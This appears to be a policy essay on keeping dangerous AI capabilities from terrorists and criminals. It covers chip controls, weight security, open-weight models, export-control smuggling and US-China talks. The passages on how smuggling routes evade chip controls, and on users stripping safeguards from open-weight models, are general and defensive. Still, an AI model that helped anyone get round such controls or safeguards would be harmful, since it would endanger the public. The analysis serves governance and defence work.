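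Forethought would go further by adding independent checks for secret loyalties and barring any one person from commanding enough military AI to carry out a coup. It also wants developers to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has sole access to them. Sharing would make it harder for a company to take over, but each additional body with access is another place from which an outside actor could steal the model.

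## Could controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation keep dangerous AI from non-state actors?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI. The model is appealing because no terrorist group has ever obtained a nuclear weapon. But nuclear controls depend on a scarce material, uranium, that governments can guard, so an AI version needs an equivalent.

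### Chips in place of uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, by three means. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. AI security covers safeguards that refuse or detect harmful requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for known pathogens.

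| Nuclear control | Proposed AI counterpart | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding fissile material | Licences and registers for advanced chips | Companies sell millions of chips and rent them out remotely |
| Secrecy about weapon designs | Security for model weights | Weights are a finished product, while a bomb design is only a plan |
| Inspections and material accounts | Location checks on chips, visits to data centres | Harmful and harmless computing look alike |
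| Help with civil nuclear power in return for restraint | A share in the benefits of AI in return for accepting rules | Anyone can already download a good model |

Under the plan for compute security, a seller would apply for a licence that lists the chips, the buyer and any intended transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras like those in nuclear plants would record between visits. New firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, could disable the chip unless it regularly received a coded approval.

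A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

(4 ÷ 2) × 200 = 400 kilometres

away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look more distant, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. With several such computers, an inspector could usually tell which country a chip is in. The inspector still wouldn't know who was using it over the internet.

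Keeping chips from a small group would require accounting about as precise as that for uranium. A rack of 72 chips, enough to run a few hundred copies of a good open-weight model, is about one part in 110,000 of the world's AI computing power in May 2026. A significant quantity of uranium-235, 25 kilograms, is about one part in 50,000 of the world's highly enriched uranium. But governments guard nearly all of that uranium, while cloud companies rent chips to customers they don't know.

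Hendrycks and colleagues expect limits on computing power to restrict rogue actors substantially, because the computing power used to train a model predicts its test scores very well (they cite a correlation above 95 per cent). This is a good reason to think that chip controls could stop a terrorist group from training a frontier model, but such a group would be unlikely to try. The correlation is much less relevant to a group that downloads a model someone else has trained.

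Security for model weights has to achieve more than secrecy about bomb designs did. The young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a credible bomb from open sources, but they had no plutonium to build it. Someone who copies a model's weights has nearly everything needed to run the model and can rent the hardware.

Hendrycks and colleagues aim to protect model weights from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders who want to leak a model on principle. They don't try to protect the weights from a great power's spies, because that could take years and drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals, they note, make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They think publishing weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, and they want an international ban on publishing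 models that match expert virologists.

*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is modelled on the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civil nuclear technology. Under it, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that accepted the rules, and use their control of the chip supply to stop others from undercutting them. The offer is probably worth less now than it was in 2024, because AI models, unlike reactors, can be downloaded, and a country that rejects the rules can still get Kimi K3.1 Pro that way.

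### The critics' case

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about it are linked to weapons. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them harmless, so broad controls would mostly restrict people who pose no danger. Horowitz and Kahn concede that AI might make it easier to acquire weapons of mass destruction, but argue that additional physics doctorates do too, and degrees aren't regulated like weapons. The comparison with doctorates seems a little glib, because an AI model can be copied a million times and each new physicist takes years to train.

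Their objection about scarcity is stronger. An export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate the supply of advanced chips for now, but Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, especially since export controls give them a reason to try. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. On this view, controls only delay others from catching up with the leaders.

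They add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how good it is. This difference makes AI less like nuclear weapons in a contest between states, but it is less reassuring about terrorism, because a model good enough to help someone make a dangerous virus will remain good enough however far the frontier advances.

Horowitz and Kahn recommend standards and sector regulators, like those for medicines and aviation, instead of an "IAEA for AI". Such bodies can make hospitals and airlines use AI more safely, but they wouldn't restrain criminal gangs, which won't apply for certification.

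Hendrycks and colleagues agree with the critics that nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published. They call such weights "irreversibly proliferated" and conclude that governments must act before publication.

### The arms control dead zone

Nuclear and chemical technology, like AI, have both civil and military uses, yet governments agreed on controls for them. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is harder to control. They argue that control depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine everything closely, and if the technology is also in wide use, this exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, because an inspection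 thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than any government could accept.

Vaynman and Volpe think that an IAEA for AI would fail even if relations between the great powers improved, because inspections could reveal the same information that a rival's spies would want. To find out whether a data centre was training a model for war, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using the model. By contrast, an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft.

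Their alternative is to leave AI itself alone and make military AI recognisable. They point to American and Soviet long-range missiles, which in the 1960s had much the same launch arrangements as space rockets. By the 1970s the two governments had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos so that they could survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground. Anyone with a spy satellite could then tell them apart. Similarly, armies could run their AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, or mark it with digital watermarks that an inspector could verify.

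A cartel of leading states and companies would set these standards, and would supply military AI or security guarantees only to countries that followed them. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons. Sellers of certified timber, for example, can charge more, and American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies will likewise want to keep selling to governments.

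The cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret lead for long or gain a great deal quickly by cheating. It would also have to avoid exposing company secrets. If AI is now speeding up AI research as much as METR's estimates suggest, members will find it harder to trust each other not to keep a secret lead or cheat.

Such a cartel would do little to stop outside actors, because its rules separate military AI from civilian AI and a terrorist would use the civilian kind. But the dead zone is a smaller obstacle here than in arms control between states. A ban on publishing expert virologist models would not need inspectors in data centres, since anyone can check whether a model is available for download, and researchers can test it. The hard part would be persuading every country with a capable developer to agree before one of them published such a model.

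### Five ways round control of computing power

Many AI rules assume that a dangerous model needs an enormous data centre, which governments can find. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes five developments that undermine this assumption: small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight models.

Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training computation can miss capable models trained with less. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, would have fallen below both thresholds, yet it scored about as well as Grok 4, which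 was well above them.

Hidden models are dangerous models that regulators don't know about. A model may be too small to report, its developer may fail to report it, or people may reach it through a server in another country. Nobody can count these models, so nobody can tell whether their number has grown. But developers use their best models internally for months before release, which leaves at least a temporary gap in what regulators have seen.

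Augmented models are finished models that someone has improved with better prompts, extra tools or a little more training. Kembery cites work in which such methods brought gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times as much training compute, for less than 1 per cent of the cost. Augmentation has clearly grown, as models now do much better when they can reason for longer, and criminals use programs such as Artex to let a cheap model operate hacking tools. A model that seemed harmless when someone downloaded it may therefore become dangerous later.

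Decentralised training combines many scattered computers, so there is no large site to inspect. In 2024 it was tiny. Akash, a marketplace for spare computing power, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized company like Stability AI might own 5,400. That November, the company Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights on computers in three continents. It used about a trillion tokens, and the usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives

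6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

or about a hundredth of what Kimi K2.5 took. Larger projects have followed, but someone who only wants a capable model still does better to download one.

Open-weight models have grown most in importance. When Kembery wrote, the best one roughly matched the original GPT-4. By November 2026, anyone could download a model that did about as well in AISI's hacking tests as a leading closed model from June. Open weights also make the other routes easier, because people can shrink, improve or hide a model they have downloaded.

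### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that such rules would weaken competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Some signatories have an obvious interest in avoiding restrictions. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run open models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

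Open weights also let researchers outside the big companies study how a model works and find its faults. They help defenders too, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during a breach. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone else.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality at once. Nobody can disable a model for every user in this way if it runs on the users' own computers.

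The main argument against open weights is that users can strip out the safeguards, and a developer who finds a dangerous flaw can't make them install a fix. Kembery describes GPT-4chan, a model trained on racist posts. People downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before Hugging Face took it down, and the removal didn't affect those copies.

The case for restriction is stronger in biology than in hacking. Defenders against hacking can use the same models, but a defence against a biological threat may take years, and most people who benefit from open weights don't need expert help with viruses. Developers could leave the most dangerous biological texts out of training and still publish the model's weights. A group with its own biologists might be able to restore some of that knowledge, but a novice would probably struggle.

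This favours a narrow ban over a general one. A ban by the United States alone would currently achieve very little, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### The controls that exist now

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Terrorists were never the main target of these restrictions, but the results show how hard it is to track chips.

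*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes five prosecutions involving companies that looked legitimate, transit through South-East Asia and relabelled goods. One inspection involved 2,107 servers. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that universities on an American blacklist still obtained the chips. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) says US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks. The Commerce Department now says that shipments to five countries will need licences, with an exception for American firms.

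Officials also make mistakes with legal sales. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. Nobody knows how many chips have reached China in all, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

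The controls have also coincided with the rise of Chinese substitutes. Mills puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers at 55 per cent in 2025, down from roughly 95 per cent in 2022, while Chinese chipmakers had 41 per cent. Still, the United States has received far more new AI computing power than China since 2022, and the controls are probably part of the reason. They can slow down a country that wants millions of chips, but rules that made cloud companies identify large customers would probably do more than customs checks to hinder a gang that wants one rack, or a few hours on somebody else's. Marketplaces like Akash might not cooperate with such rules.

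American reviews of new AI models leave out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The president's order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews and excluded any mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government can get access to a model during the 30 days before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua adds that the government might review such models later if their capabilities increased sharply.

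A later review would not help with weights already online. The exemption made some sense in August, when open models were less capable than the best closed ones, but a model can be dangerous without being the most capable. Companies also know little about what the government is looking for. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the assessments are classified, that developers will see results only "as appropriate", and that no standard defines which models count as frontier models.

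Washington has not banned Chinese open-weight models either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead describes limits on government purchases and technical measures against distillation. Anthropic, for example, has stopped users from editing a conversation's history, because such edits can help them extract the model's reasoning. Measures like this may slow the companies that publish open weights, but they don't affect models already published.

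### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A ban on publishing the most dangerous weights would need both the United States and China to take part. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), which draws on seven years of unofficial talks, describes a shared concern about cyber and biological risks from AI. These are also the main risks from terrorists and criminals.

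Progress since then has been modest. In September the two governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). But Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit that month without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). No published agreement commits either country to keep dangerous models from non-state actors.

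An incident line could help the two governments deal with an attack, for example if criminals used a Chinese model against American hospitals and Washington suspected Beijing. It wouldn't stop the criminals from getting the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues see a precedent in the 1990s, when the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. But Russia gave up nothing of value by locking up its uranium, whereas Chinese companies win users and influence by publishing their weights. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) also warns that the United States and China have different priorities, politics and business models. A limit confined to biology seems the most likely one for the two governments to agree on, because China's developers would lose much less from it than from a general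 limit.

### Tighter control and concentrated power

Most measures that keep capable AI from outside actors also leave more of it with developers and governments.

| Measure | Effect on outside actors | Effect on developers and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing strong weights | A longer wait for a model without supervision | Outsiders have fewer independent models with which to check them |
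| Chips that need regular approval | Stolen chips stop working | Whoever issues the approvals can switch off a rival |
| Release only to chosen defenders | A longer wait to buy access | The developer decides who gets protection first |
| Stronger security for weights | Theft gets harder | Little change, though secrecy can also hide misuse |
| Screening of DNA orders | Biological attacks get harder | Almost none |

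Chip approvals show the problem most clearly, because a government that could disable a terrorist's stolen chips could also disable the computers of an opposition newspaper or a foreign ally. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some rules for AI could protect the leading companies from new competitors. A cartel would do this almost by design, since its members would have privileges that others lacked.

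How much concentration to accept depends on which danger is nearer. If a model could soon let a small group start a pandemic, it would be better for a time to have fewer owners of such models. If a company or a president is closer to taking over a government, open weights are one of the few protections that don't depend on that company or president. Securing weights and screening DNA orders involve much less of this trade-off, so governments have good reason to start with those.

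### What delay is worth

Nuclear controls have prevented terrorists from getting the bomb for eighty years. Controls on AI are unlikely to do as well, because the cost of any given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI's figure for the price of running models is a 13-fold fall each year. Suppose a control made some dangerous use of AI 100 times as expensive. At that rate, the price would be back where it started after

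ln 100 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 1.8 years

The cost of AI capabilities may start to fall more slowly, and cheap models may never gain some skills. But a bomb still needs about as much uranium as it did in 1945, so nuclear controls don't weaken the way AI controls do when costs fall.

A delay reduces the danger only if people use the time to prepare. Take a capability that reaches outside actors six months after it first appears, when a good defence will take two years. The public is exposed for 18 months. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent in each of those months, the total risk is

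1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17%

Another six months' delay cuts the exposure to 12 months and the risk to about 11 per cent. If nobody is working on a defence, the same delay only postpones the danger.

The value of delay therefore varies widely. A Council on Foreign Relations expert wants to use tighter export controls to gain time for upgrading encryption, which is a large job, but engineers know how to do it. Cloud companies need little extra time to repair software flaws, while old factories may need years. An extra year before anyone published an AI model with a virologist's expertise could be more valuable than all of these, if governments used that year to make every company that sells DNA screen its orders.
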